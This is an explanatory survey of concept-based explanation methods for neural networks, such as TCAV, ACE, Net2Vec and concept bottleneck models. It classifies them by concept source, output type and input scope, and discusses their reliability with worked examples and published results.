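# Classifying concept-based explanation methods by concept source, output type and input scope

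## Concept models and the three questions used to classify them

Concept-based explanation methods describe what happens inside a neural network using ideas that people have words for, such as "striped", "wheel" or "head". They belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field concerned with making the behaviour and inner workings of machine-learning models understandable to people. Most of these methods start from an already trained network, usually one that classifies images or detects objects in them, and search its internal numbers for a pattern that corresponds to a given idea.

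Early work produced images that strongly activate single units of a network. In 2017, Network Dissection matched single units to words, and within about a year Net2Vec and TCAV tied each word to a combination of many units. ACE, which needs no list of words at the start, followed in 2019. *Concept Embedding Analysis* (Schwalbe, 2022) reviews more than thirty variants and proposes a scheme for classifying them. Its guiding examples come from computer vision.

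### From a pedestrian detector to a concept model

Suppose a detector in a car outputs "person" and draws a box around a pedestrian. An engineer who has to vouch for its safety wants to know whether the network represents "head" in reaching that answer, but the detector has no output for heads. Schwalbe gives body parts in a pedestrian detector as an example of the concepts of main interest, which are those the final output leaves out. As Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision*, the presence of a head should imply the presence of a person, and an engineer who can read "head" from the network can look for images on which the detector breaks that rule.

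Each layer of a neural network turns the previous layer's output into new numbers, called its activations. If a layer has n activations, every input to the network becomes a point in an n-dimensional vector space, the latent space of that layer. In convolutional networks, the usual type in this literature, a convolutional layer consists of filters, each of which slides over the previous layer's output and responds to one pattern. The responses of one filter form a grid, called a channel, and all the channels together make up the activation map. Each cell of the map corresponds to a region of the input image and holds one number per channel. For example, a late layer with 7 by 7 cells and 512 channels has 7 × 7 × 512 = 25,088 activations, with 512 in each cell and 49 in each channel.

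A heatmap, or saliency map, would be a more familiar tool for the engineer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, describe a basic form that takes the network's score h_k(x) for class k on image x and computes its derivative ∂h_k(x)/∂x_{a,b} with respect to the pixel at position (a, b). The map highlights pixels with a large derivative. It may well highlight the area around the pedestrian's head, and the engineer would then know that those pixels mattered for this prediction. The engineer still wouldn't know whether the network responds there to a head, a round outline or a dark patch against the sky, or what it will do on the next image. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, attribute this limitation to the level of abstraction, because people think in groups of similar examples and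 a heatmap only assigns weights to single pixels.

Kim and colleagues tested how much people can learn from such maps. They built a dataset with three classes (zebra, cab and cucumber) and wrote a caption into each image, sometimes the right word and sometimes a random one. They trained four networks on versions with different shares of wrong captions, then tested them on images without captions. A network whose accuracy held up must have relied on the picture, so the results gave an approximate ground truth. They then showed 50 people two kinds of saliency maps from one of two networks and asked how important the picture and the caption were to the model. The maps conveyed the right answer 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%, and people were about as confident when wrong as when right. The test covered only two saliency methods and three classes, so it is a reason for caution about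 heatmaps but not conclusive evidence against them. Yeh and colleagues later wrote that people almost always answered correctly when given TCAV scores instead, but the original experiment gave people only saliency maps. Kim and colleagues compared the TCAV scores with the ground truth themselves.

Replacing pixels with concepts requires a definition of a concept, and authors differ on what that should be. Schwalbe defines a concept as a notion that natural language can describe and that someone could use to label an image or a patch of one. This includes whole scenes ("rainy"), objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019), which introduced ACE, gives no precise definition but lists three properties that a good concept explanation should have: each example of a concept means something on its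 own, the examples resemble one another, and the concept is necessary for predicting the class correctly. Lee and colleagues quote a definition that also requires a concept to be important for the model's decision, but they prefer the linguistic definition. The engineer has reason to prefer it too, because a definition that requires importance would hide the finding that the detector represents "head" but does not use it.

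The search uses a concept model, a simple function that takes activations from one layer and predicts something about the concept. Schwalbe requires it to be global, meaning that the same function is used for every input, and simple enough not to add a second opaque component. Simplicity also matters because a large network attached to the layer might itself learn to recognize heads from activations that encode little more than edges, and its success would then show little about the detector.

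The most common concept model is linear. For a vector of activations a, it computes

score = w·a + b = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ + b

and answers "yes" if the score is above zero. The weights w are the concept vector, which Kim and colleagues named the concept activation vector (CAV), and b is a constant that shifts the threshold. Geometrically, the points with score zero form a flat boundary (a hyperplane) through the latent space, w stands at right angles to it, and the score divided by the length of w is the distance of a from the boundary, with a sign for the side. To find w and b, the engineer collects images with heads and images without, records their activations, and minimises the total classification error over both sets. A toy case with two channels shows the arithmetic. With w = (2, −1) and b = −2, the activations (3, 1) score 6 − 1 − 2 = 3, a "yes", while (1, 2) score 2 − 2 − 2 =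 −2, a "no". The first channel counts for the concept and the second against it.

The fitted model's performance on new images roughly measures how well the layer encodes the concept. A good score shows that the layer contains the information in a form that a weighted sum can detect. A poor score is harder to interpret, because a concept may be present without being linearly separable. *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* (2025) notes that researchers also use non-linear models for such cases.

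In the other standard form, the concept vector is the centre of a cluster. The model measures the distance ‖a − w‖ and outputs "yes" if a lies within some radius of w, or if w is nearer than any other centre. Schwalbe contrasts the linear model's flat boundary with this model's spherical one. The linear model gives a very high score to a point far out in the direction of w, whereas a model with a fixed radius outputs "no" because the point is too far from the centre. The contrast shrinks when the model picks the nearest of several centres. Expanding the square gives ‖a − w‖² = ‖a‖² − 2w·a + ‖w‖². Because ‖a‖² is the same for every centre, a lies nearer to u than to v exactly when (u − v)·a > (‖u‖² − ‖v‖²)/2, which is a linear model with u − v as its concept vector.

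Kůr, Kukučka and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework of Concept-based Explainable AI with Completeness Guarantees*, separate two things that the word "score" covers. They define a concept as a function from inputs to the interval from 0 to 1, and split the function that extracts it from a layer into a probe π and an activation function σ. For TCAV, the probe is the weighted sum above, written as π(z) = ⟨w, z⟩ + β, where z stands for the activations and β for the constant, and σ turns any value above zero into 1 and the rest into 0. In other methods, the probe produces a vector or a grid of values. Two methods may therefore use the same form of weighted sum but give different kinds of answer, which is one reason to classify the answer separately.

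The meaning of "concept model" varies across the field. *Interpreto* (2025), a software library for explaining transformer models, uses the term for the map between activations and all the concepts at once. Schwalbe uses it for a model of a single concept.

### Schwalbe's six aspects

*Is Disentanglement all you need?* (Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues, 2021), which Schwalbe credits as the first review of the area, had earlier divided concept methods much more coarsely, into two classes. Concept bottleneck models are built to predict concepts on the way to the final answer, while post-hoc extraction methods take concepts out of a finished network. Two classes were enough for the paper's main aim, a practical comparison with neighbouring research on disentangled representations. But the post-hoc class included both methods that require the concepts to be specified beforehand and methods that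 leave a person to inspect and name the results, a difference the paper mentions only as a limitation of the class.

Schwalbe cast a wider net. The search started from four well-known papers (Network Dissection, Net2Vec, TCAV and ACE), followed references two levels deep, and added a keyword search on Google Scholar. The review kept only methods that are global and that tie concepts to vectors or subspaces of a latent space. From these Schwalbe derived six aspects in which methods differ:

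- Supervision: either people specify the concept in advance through labelled examples, or the method mines patterns from the activations and somebody gives them a meaning afterwards.
- Output type, which Schwalbe calls the label type: the concept model may answer yes or no, or return a mask, a position, one of several values (square, ellipse or heart for "shape"), a number, or several numbers.
- Input scope: the concept model receives the full layer, a window of neighbouring cells, one cell of the activation map, or one channel.
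- Model type and optimisation: the model may be linear, a clustering, a matrix factorisation or a small neural network, and there are several ways to fit each, with or without constraints such as sparsity.
- Built-in or post-hoc: some methods shape the network so that it contains the concepts, and others leave it as it is.
- Distance measure: Euclidean distance, cosine similarity or the dot product serves to find concept vectors and to compare them.

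The distinction between built-in and post-hoc is the most fundamental, because it changes what the engineer can find out. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than a hundred papers on concept bottleneck models, describes the built-in case. An encoder turns the input into a vector, a second function turns that vector into concept activations, and a predictor computes the final answer from the concept activations alone. A pedestrian detector of this kind would have a unit for "head" because its makers trained one. People can also intervene by changing a concept's value. In one of the survey's examples, a network wrongly gives the concept "bed" a value of 0.8 in a picture of a living room. When a user sets the value to 0.0, the prediction changes to "living room" without retraining.

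To explain a detector that already exists, the engineer needs a post-hoc method, which fits concept models to the activations of the finished network and leaves its predictions unchanged. Kim and colleagues choose the post-hoc route for the same practical reason, noting that people who have a working high-performance model may not want to build a new one.

Each kind of method has its own weakness, and Kazhdan and colleagues measured both on small artificial images of geometric shapes. Their concept bottleneck models needed labels for almost 40% of the training points before average concept accuracy passed 60%. The post-hoc method used only 500 labelled images, about 1% of the annotations, but its accuracy on a concept fell as the network's task depended less on that concept. If the same holds for real detectors, the engineer may fail to find "head" because the detector can recognise people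 without it.

Supervision, output type and input scope matter most to someone using or comparing methods, because they determine what the engineer must supply, what the method returns, and which activations the result depends on. A reader can usually identify all three from a description of the method without knowing how the model was fitted. Model type and distance measure are closer to engineering choices, and they are often paired. In Schwalbe's tables, most linear models for labelled concepts use the dot product, though CHAIN is a linear method that uses Euclidean distance. The choice between built-in and post-hoc methods comes before the three questions, which apply to both kinds. Schwalbe fills in the same columns for bottleneck models as for TCAV.

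Schwalbe does not rank the aspects this way. The review covers built-in methods and then post-hoc ones, which it divides by supervision. Later authors have mostly kept those two divisions. Lee and colleagues, who include Schwalbe, use them to organize their overview, *Interpreto* describes them as the two axes of the field, and Kůr and colleagues also start from them. Output type and input scope, the more distinctive part of the 2022 scheme, have become details in the descriptions of individual methods.

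### Placing a method

The scheme classifies fitted concept models, and one paper may contain several. Three questions, answered one at a time, determine each model's class.

1. Did anybody label examples of this particular concept before the fitting? If so, the concept is predefined, and otherwise it is mined. Names that people give to the results afterwards do not count, and neither do the class labels of the original task.
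2. Given one input, what does the concept model return? Scores that the authors compute later, from the concept vector and the rest of the network, belong to a different step.
3. Which activations go into a single value of that answer? In the engineer's layer it would be all 25,088 for the full layer, 4,608 for a window of 3 by 3 cells, 512 for one cell and 49 for one channel.

TCAV uses a predefined concept, its concept model answers yes or no, and its scope is the full layer. An analyst supplies example images of the concept, such as photographs of striped things, and a set of random photographs. Kim and colleagues flatten each image's whole activation map into one vector, and a linear classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. The TCAV score is a separate measure that describes a class. It is the share of images in the class whose class score would rise if their activations moved slightly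 in the direction of the concept vector. Although this score lies between 0 and 1, the concept model's own output is still yes or no.

*Net2Vec* (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) also needs labelled examples. It learns one weight per filter and applies the same weights at every cell, which yields a mask of where the concept appears. The mask covers the entire grid, but each of its values depends on only one cell, and this determines the answer to the third question. A variant in the same paper first averages each channel over all positions and then gives a yes-or-no answer for the whole image. Because the average uses every cell, the variant is a full-layer method, so the paper appears in two places.

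In ACE, Ghorbani and colleagues cut the images of one class into segments, enlarge each segment to the normal input size, pass it through the network and cluster the resulting activations. The concepts are mined, since nobody labels them, and a segment either belongs to a cluster or does not. The concept model receives the full layer for each enlarged segment, so ACE does not have a small input scope, even though it works with pieces of images. The images are cut before they enter the network.

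Regression Concept Vectors differ from TCAV only in output type, because they predict a number. In *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018) use tissue images with measured concepts, such as the area of cell nuclei. They fit a least-squares regression that predicts each measurement from the layer's flattened activations.

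Non-negative matrix factorisation approximates the activations of every cell in a set of images as mixtures of a few non-negative directions, which are the concept vectors. Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020) call their framework ICE in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, while Schwalbe lists it as NCAV. Its concepts are mined and its scope is one cell. Schwalbe classifies the output as a mask, but the factorisation gives each cell a graded score. Zhang and colleagues turn these scores into a mask for display by rescaling them and cutting them off at 0.5.

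| Method | Concept source | Output type | Input scope | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV (Kim and colleagues) | predefined | yes or no | full layer | separates concept images from random ones |
| Net2Vec (Fong and Vedaldi), main variant | predefined | mask | one cell | weights the filters and marks where the concept is |
| ACE (Ghorbani and colleagues) | mined | yes or no | full layer | clusters enlarged image segments |
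| Regression Concept Vectors (Graziani and colleagues) | predefined | number | full layer | fits a measured quantity |
| Non-negative matrix factorisation (Zhang and colleagues) | mined | mask, from graded scores | one cell | splits cells into a few recurring directions |

The third question makes sense only if each cell has a place in the image. Lee and colleagues warn that vision transformers, a newer type of image network, break the direct link between neurons and image positions that nearly all methods for concepts in parts of an image rely on. "One cell" needs a new definition for these networks before anyone can fill in the second-to-last column.

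Two terms in this literature mislead readers. Schwalbe calls supervised post-hoc analysis "concept localization" and unsupervised post-hoc analysis "concept mining". In concept localization, the analyst locates the concept's direction in latent space. TCAV counts as concept localization although it outputs only yes or no for the whole image, while matrix factorisation does not count although it shows where in the image a concept lies. Schwalbe also uses "localization" in the ordinary sense, for instance when explaining that Net2Vec works on single cells in order to find where a concept is in the image.

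An explanation is local if it covers one prediction and global if it covers a class or the whole model. A concept model with a small input scope can still give global explanations. In matrix factorisation, for example, the concept model receives one cell at a time, and Zhang and colleagues get both kinds of explanation from it. For a class, they show typical images of each concept together with its weight. For a single image, they multiply each concept's average score by that weight, and the products plus a constant add up to approximately the network's score for the class. Net2Vec also receives single cells, but it learns one global vector per concept. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions in Vision DNN Feature Spaces* (2023) therefore uses it as a global baseline for comparison with local concept vectors.

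## Concepts defined in advance from labelled examples

People who choose a concept before the analysis define it with examples, and may need very few. Kim and colleagues collected 30 pictures per concept from an image search engine to study how a network recognises dumbbells. They found that "arms" mattered more to the class than the other concepts they tried. Different pictures might have led to a different answer, and the results could not have included a concept for which nobody had collected pictures.

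### TCAV step by step

TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors) produces a score for one concept, one class and one layer. For example, the score can measure how much "striped" matters to the class "zebra" at a given layer.

1. Fit a linear concept model that separates the layer's activations for striped things from those for random photographs, and scale its concept vector to length 1. Call the result v. Neither set of photographs has to come from the network's training data.
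2. For each zebra image x, compute the gradient of the zebra score with respect to the layer's activations, and take its dot product with v: S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v. Here f(x) stands for the activations and h for the rest of the network, up to the zebra score.
3. Report the share of zebra images for which S(x) is positive.

S(x) is a directional derivative. It measures how fast the zebra score changes when the activations move a small step in the direction of v. Only the gradient in step 2 uses the zebra output; the fitting in step 1 does not.

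Take a layer with two activations, a concept vector v = (0.6, 0.8) and four zebra images. Their gradients and derivatives are:

- (1, 0) gives 0.6 + 0 = 0.6
- (−1, 2) gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1.0
- (−2, 1) gives −1.2 + 0.8 = −0.4
- (0, −1) gives 0 − 0.8 = −0.8

Two of the four derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.5, which analysts read as "no consistent influence". The score doesn't depend on the size of the derivatives, so four derivatives of 0.001 would give a score of 1, the same as four derivatives of 100. Kim and colleagues counted signs because the result is easy to read for a whole class, and they noted that another measure could include magnitude.

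In their caption experiment, Kim and colleagues knew roughly what each network relied on, and the scores agreed with this. All four networks relied mainly on the picture to recognise cabs, and the picture concept scored high in each. For cucumbers, both the picture concept's score and accuracy on images without captions rose as the captions in the training data became less reliable. Kim and colleagues also examined a network that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm typical of level 2 had a high score for level 1, and the network often mistook level 1 for level 2.

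### The significance test and its limits

Any two sets of images yield a vector, even two random ones. To guard against meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues repeat the fitting, typically 500 times, with a new batch of random images each time. A two-sided t-test then compares the mean score with 0.5. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of hypotheses, so 0.05 becomes 0.025 for two hypotheses. In one layer, the test removed "dotted" as a concept for zebras despite its high score.

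The test is easy to pass. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error over 500 runs is 0.1/√500, or about 0.0045, so an average of 0.52 passes by a wide margin. The test also cannot detect bias in the concept images, because they stay the same in every run.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, warn that an analyst may get a score of 0.7 in one run and 0.5 in the next. They proved that the variance of the concept vector falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of random images, and confirmed this on images, text, tables and multimodal data. Four times as many random images therefore halve the typical error in the vector. The score may still vary between runs, even with more data, because a small change in the vector can flip the sign of a derivative near zero. Suppose a fifth zebra image has the gradient (4, −3), whose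 derivative along (0.6, 0.8) is exactly zero. If the fitted vector is (0.62, 0.785), the derivative is about +0.12 and the image counts fully. If it is (0.58, 0.815), the derivative is about −0.12 and the image does not count.

Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth function, Φ(αS), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises gradually from 0 to 1, and α sets how steeply it rises. With α = 1, the four derivatives of the worked example contribute 0.73, 0.84, 0.34 and 0.21, and the score is their average, 0.53. An image with a derivative near zero contributes about one half, even if a slight tilt of the vector changes the derivative's sign. Schnoor and colleagues also question averaging over many runs. If the total number of images is fixed, more runs mean fewer images per run and a noisier vector in each. Assuming the vectors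 are normally distributed, they show that one vector fitted on all the images, with a suitable α, matches the average of many runs and has no larger variance.

### When no flat boundary separates the concept

This approach assumes that a flat boundary can separate striped things from the rest. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Concept Activation Regions*, argue that there is no reason to expect such a boundary, because the network never received labels for "striped". Their example is a classifier for tigers, lions, cows and zebras. Its last layer has to make the four classes linearly separable, but this does not guarantee that a flat boundary can separate tigers and zebras from lions and cows.

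Suppose four classes lie at the corners of a square, with zebras at (1, 1), tigers at (−1, −1), lions at (1, −1) and cows at (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one class from the other three. But a linear model for "striped" would need w₁ + w₂ + b > 0 for zebras and −w₁ − w₂ + b > 0 for tigers, and adding the two gives b > 0. Adding the corresponding inequalities for lions and cows, which are not striped, gives b < 0, so no such model exists.

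Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept by a region. They use a kernel κ(h, h′), a function that is large when h and h′ are close together in latent space. The concept density at a point h is its average kernel value with the positive examples minus its average with the negative ones, and the region consists of the points where this density is positive. With κ = exp(−distance²), the density is (1 + e⁻⁸)/2 − e⁻⁴, about 0.48, at the zebra corner and about −0.48 at the lion corner. The region correctly includes the two striped animals. In practice, they fit a support vector classifier with such a kernel, which gives a similar boundary using only some of the examples.

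A region has no single direction, so there is nothing to take a derivative along. The replacement for the TCAV score, called TCAR, is the share of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region. Crabbé and van der Schaar compared both scores with the true share of images in each class that show the concept, according to human labels. They used three networks, for handwritten digits, heartbeats and bird species. The correlations were:

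| Data | TCAR | TCAV |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Heartbeats | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Bird species | 0.86 | 0.52 |

TCAV linked yellow wings to American crows, which are black, and missed the curves in the digit 2.

The regions clearly detect concepts better, but this test doesn't show whether they explain the network better, because it favours TCAR. Both the test and TCAR measure how often a concept is present in a class, whereas TCAV measures how the class score reacts to a change. Perfect concept labels produced without any access to the network would score 1.00. The crow score could come from a fault in the concept vector or from a real but odd property of the bird classifier, and the correlation doesn't show which.

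The two methods belong to the same class under Schwalbe's three questions because they differ only in the shape of the boundary, which is part of the model type.

### Building the concepts into the network

The doctor who reviewed the eye-disease results wanted the network to give aneurysms less weight at level 1. TCAV offers no way to make that change, but concept bottleneck models do. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) takes an ordinary network, resizes one layer to have one unit per concept, and trains each unit to match its concept's labels. The resulting network is f(g(x)), where g predicts the concepts and f predicts the final answer from them.

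They compare three ways of training the two parts. Let c be the true concept labels and y the true answer.

- In independent training, g learns to predict c from x, and f separately learns to predict y from the true c. At test time f nevertheless receives the predictions g(x).
- In sequential training, g learns first in the same way, and f then learns to predict y from g(x).
- In joint training, both learn together by minimising the error on y plus λ times the error on c. A λ near zero gives an ordinary network, and a very large λ approaches sequential training.

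Koh and colleagues tested these models on knee X-rays labelled with 10 clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and a severity grade from 0 to 3. They also used photographs of 200 bird species labelled with 112 attributes, such as wing colour. For comparison, they trained a standard network and then fitted linear concept models to its activations, as in TCAV. X-ray errors are root-mean-square errors.

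| Training | X-ray grade error | X-ray concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Standard, concepts fitted afterwards | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The bottleneck reduced task accuracy on the bird images but not on the X-rays, and joint training recovered most of the loss. On both datasets, concepts built into the model were much more accurate than concepts fitted after training.

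The main benefit of a bottleneck is that people can correct its concepts. When Koh and colleagues replaced two predicted X-ray concepts with their true values, the grade error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best when they replaced all ten, because its f had been trained on true concept labels. Without corrections it did slightly worse than the others, because f then received predicted concepts, which it had not been trained on. *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025) treats sequential training as the compromise, because it avoids this mismatch and still trains the concepts without regard to the final answer.

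After joint training with λ = 0.01 on the X-rays, supplying the true concept values made the predicted grade slightly less accurate, so the units no longer matched their names well. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) shows that jointly trained units can also carry extra information about the answer, a problem known as leakage.

The bird attribute labels were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows were labelled as having black wings, every crow got the label "black wings", including crows whose wings are not visible in the photograph. The unit trained on this label may therefore partly learn to detect whether a bird looks like a crow.

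### Concepts that nobody listed

A method with predefined concepts can only provide information about the concepts on its list. An experiment that Koh and colleagues designed for another purpose illustrates this limit. They cut birds out of their photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds, so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training. At test time they shuffled the places. The standard network then misclassified 62.7% of the birds, compared with 48 to 50% for the bottleneck models. All the models evidently depended on the background to some degree. An analyst who ran TCAV on the standard network with the 112 bird attributes would get 112 scores per species, but none would reveal this dependence because none of the attributes describes the background.

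Lengthening the list of concepts requires more labelling, and Schwalbe names the need for richly and densely labelled data as a difficulty common to all supervised concept analysis. People also have trouble reading long lists. *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) found that 125 online participants recognised 72% of the concepts present in an image when given 8 concepts, and 57% when given 32. Explanations with 8 concepts let them predict the network's answer 65% of the time, only slightly better than the 60% they reached with example images alone. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend at most 32 concepts, but the methods they examined used from 112 to 1,197.

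### A different example set, a different explanation

The list of concepts usually comes from whichever dataset already has concept labels. In their main experiment, Ramaswamy and colleagues measured how much the choice of dataset matters. They used the same methods to explain one network, trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene, once with ADE20k (19,733 labelled images) and once with Pascal (10,103). Any difference between the explanations therefore had to come from the images and their labels.

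The simplest method was a regression that predicts the network's answer from the concepts present in each image. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal and ice rink, among others, when using ADE20k, but by plaything and road when using Pascal. Network Dissection gave very different labels, depending on the dataset, to about half of the 123 units that both datasets strongly activated (60 units according to the paper's main text, 69 according to its appendix). For example, it labelled unit 239 "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

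For TCAV, the comparison covered 32 concepts that were common enough in the data. The average cosine similarity between a concept's ADE20k vector and its Pascal vector was about 0.08, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and slightly below zero for "rock". The layer has 512 activations, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.04 above or below zero, so most of these pairs were hardly more alike than random vectors. The classifiers still performed well, with an average area under the ROC curve of 92 on ADE20k and 88 on Pascal, on a scale where guessing scores 50 and a perfect classifier scores 100.

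These two facts are compatible, because a layer with hundreds of activations offers many ways to tell rocks from other things, and the best one depends on what else is in the pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Pascal's bedrooms tend to show a person or an animal on a bed, and ADE20k's show the whole room, so a classifier for "bed" can rely on different cues in each dataset. The comparison covers only one network, and it covers the vectors, not the TCAV scores computed from them. The scores could in principle still agree, but they depend on derivatives along the vectors, so if the vectors are nearly perpendicular, agreement would be luck. Wenkmann and Garreau list further sources of variation that others have found, including the layer, related concepts and the concept's position in the image.

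Ramaswamy and colleagues advise choosing concept images that resemble the network's training data. Few such datasets with concept labels exist, as they admit.

They also question the concepts themselves. One of their explanations describes "bathroom" in terms of toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, but when they fitted linear models to a network's features, all five were harder to learn than "bathroom". If a network is worse at detecting bathtubs than bathrooms, it can hardly recognise bathrooms mainly by their bathtubs. They conclude that explanations should use only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. That may be too strict, since a weak bathtub signal could still contribute, but there is reason to distrust an explanation made up entirely of concepts that are harder to learn than the class.

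### Encoded or used

A network may not use a concept on the list in its decisions, even if the concept has good examples and an accurate classifier. Schnoor and colleagues treat the classifier's accuracy as evidence about whether the layer encodes the concept, and the derivative along the concept vector as evidence about whether the network uses it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites evidence that a network can encode a concept without using it. Ravichander and colleagues recovered concepts with high accuracy from networks whose task did not require them, and Elazar and colleagues removed a property from a network's activations and often found the predictions unchanged.

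A medical example from Crabbé and van der Schaar shows how easily one can move from finding that a concept can be recovered from a layer to assuming that the network uses it. They trained a network to predict death from prostate cancer using data on 171,942 patients. Its inputs included two tissue scores, but not the grade from 1 to 5 that doctors use to summarise them. Classifiers on the last hidden layer recovered the grade with 90 to 100% accuracy, and Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that the network had rediscovered the grading system. However, a classifier could also work out the grade from a layer that merely passes on the two scores, whether or not the network's prediction depends on anything like a grade.

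Naming a classifier after a concept makes it easier to misjudge what the classifier detects. *Probing the Probes* (2025) warns of confirmation bias, because somebody who trains a classifier for "head" will readily believe that it detects heads. One partial check is to sort unrelated images by their similarity to the concept vector. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by their similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest, which suggests that the vector partly represented suits.

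### Changing the concept in the image

TCAV's derivative is meant to measure use, but it measures the effect of moving along a vector, and the vector may point at something other than the concept. Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, propose changing the concept itself. For a concept C that is present or absent, a classifier f and images I, they define

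CaCE = E[f(I) | do(C = 1)] − E[f(I) | do(C = 0)].

The "do" means setting the concept to that value and leaving everything else unchanged. The formula gives the average difference in the classifier's output between images with the concept added and the same images with it removed.

Goyal and colleagues' simplest test uses pictures of a single bar. The network classifies the bar as horizontal or vertical, and the concept is the bar's colour. In one version, 90% of the horizontal bars were red and 90% of the vertical ones were green. The network still learned to ignore colour. Its predictions stayed the same when the bars were recoloured, so the causal effect was zero, but the TCAV score was 1.0. When they raised the correlation to 99%, the network used colour, with a causal effect of 0.58, and the TCAV score was again 1.0.

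Goyal and colleagues suspect that the correlation between colour and class distorted the TCAV score. If most of the red examples were horizontal bars, the vector for "red" would partly point towards "horizontal", and a more balanced set of examples might fix that. Counting only the signs of the derivatives could produce the same result, because a tiny positive derivative on every image also gives a score of 1.0. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a concept with a TCAV score of 1.0 sometimes has little effect.

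The causal effect is harder to obtain. It requires images in which one concept has changed while all others stay fixed, which is impossible if two concepts exclude each other. Goyal and colleagues could produce such images exactly for bars and for scenes with an object pasted in. For other images they trained a generative model on data with concept labels, but such a model can learn the correlations it is supposed to remove, for instance by adding cars whenever it adds bicycles. They tried two versions. On the pasted-object data with the strongest correlation, where the true effect was 0.69, one version estimated 0.65 and the other 0.35.

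*A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations* drops the assumption that the other concepts stay fixed. Besides the classifier and an image generator, it requires a causal model of how the concepts influence one another. In its example, a classifier labels celebrity photographs as attractive or not, and adding makeup also changes how pointed the nose and how arched the eyebrows appear. The main measure, the probability of sufficiency, is the probability that adding a concept would produce a certain prediction, among images that have neither the concept nor that prediction. For adding makeup to images of young women labelled unattractive, this probability was 0.41 with makeup's effects on other concepts included and 0.35 without them.

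The contrast with TCAV is again large. For arched eyebrows, the TCAV score among women was 0.995, while the probability that arching the eyebrows would change the label to "attractive" was 0.034. The paper suggests correlated concepts as a possible reason, and also notes that the two numbers measure different things. Both could be correct if arched eyebrows push nearly every face slightly towards "attractive" but hardly ever far enough to change the label. The second number is probably more useful for deciding whether eyebrows matter to this classifier's output.

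The method relies heavily on human judgement, however. The researchers used a language model to help decide which concepts cause which, and the resulting graph has an arrow from gender to smiling that they defend only as a simplification. The generator has to change one concept without disturbing the rest, which they checked by looking at the pictures. The listed concepts must also be independent of everything else in the image. The researchers advise against choosing concepts by what the classifier ought to use, since that could hide unwanted behaviour. They chose their own from the 40 attributes that came with the photographs, based on correlation with the target.

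## Concepts mined from the network's activations

When Ghorbani and colleagues applied ACE to a standard image classifier, the most important concept for "basketball" was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They found a jersey in 48 of 50 training pictures of the class. Mining methods can find such concepts without anyone listing them first, but they return unnamed patterns. The analyst then has to find out what each pattern means, whether the network relies on it, and whether another run would produce it again.

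### Clustering image segments

The full ACE procedure explains one class at a time, in five steps.

1. Cut 50 images of the class into segments at three resolutions, with 15, 50 and 80 segments per image. Large segments tend to contain whole objects, and small ones contain parts, textures or colours.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size, fill any empty area with grey, and record the activations of one layer.
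3. Sort the segments into 25 clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and moves each centre to the average of its points.
4. Keep the 40 segments nearest to each centre, and drop clusters that are small or come from only a few images.
5. Compute a TCAV score for each remaining cluster, using its segments as the concept's examples.

Clustering works here because distances in the late layers of such networks roughly match people's judgements of visual similarity. However, the procedure discards most of the segments. Fifty images yield 7,250 segments, and 25 clusters of 40 hold at most 1,000 of them. Zhang and colleagues object that nobody can tell how much of the network's information is lost.

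Ghorbani and colleagues ran ACE on 100 classes and asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images, five of which showed the same concept. People chose correctly 99% of the time for ACE's concepts and 97% for concepts from a hand-labelled dataset. The researchers also pasted segments of each class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, the network recognised more than 80% of these collages, so it needed the right textures and parts but not their arrangement.

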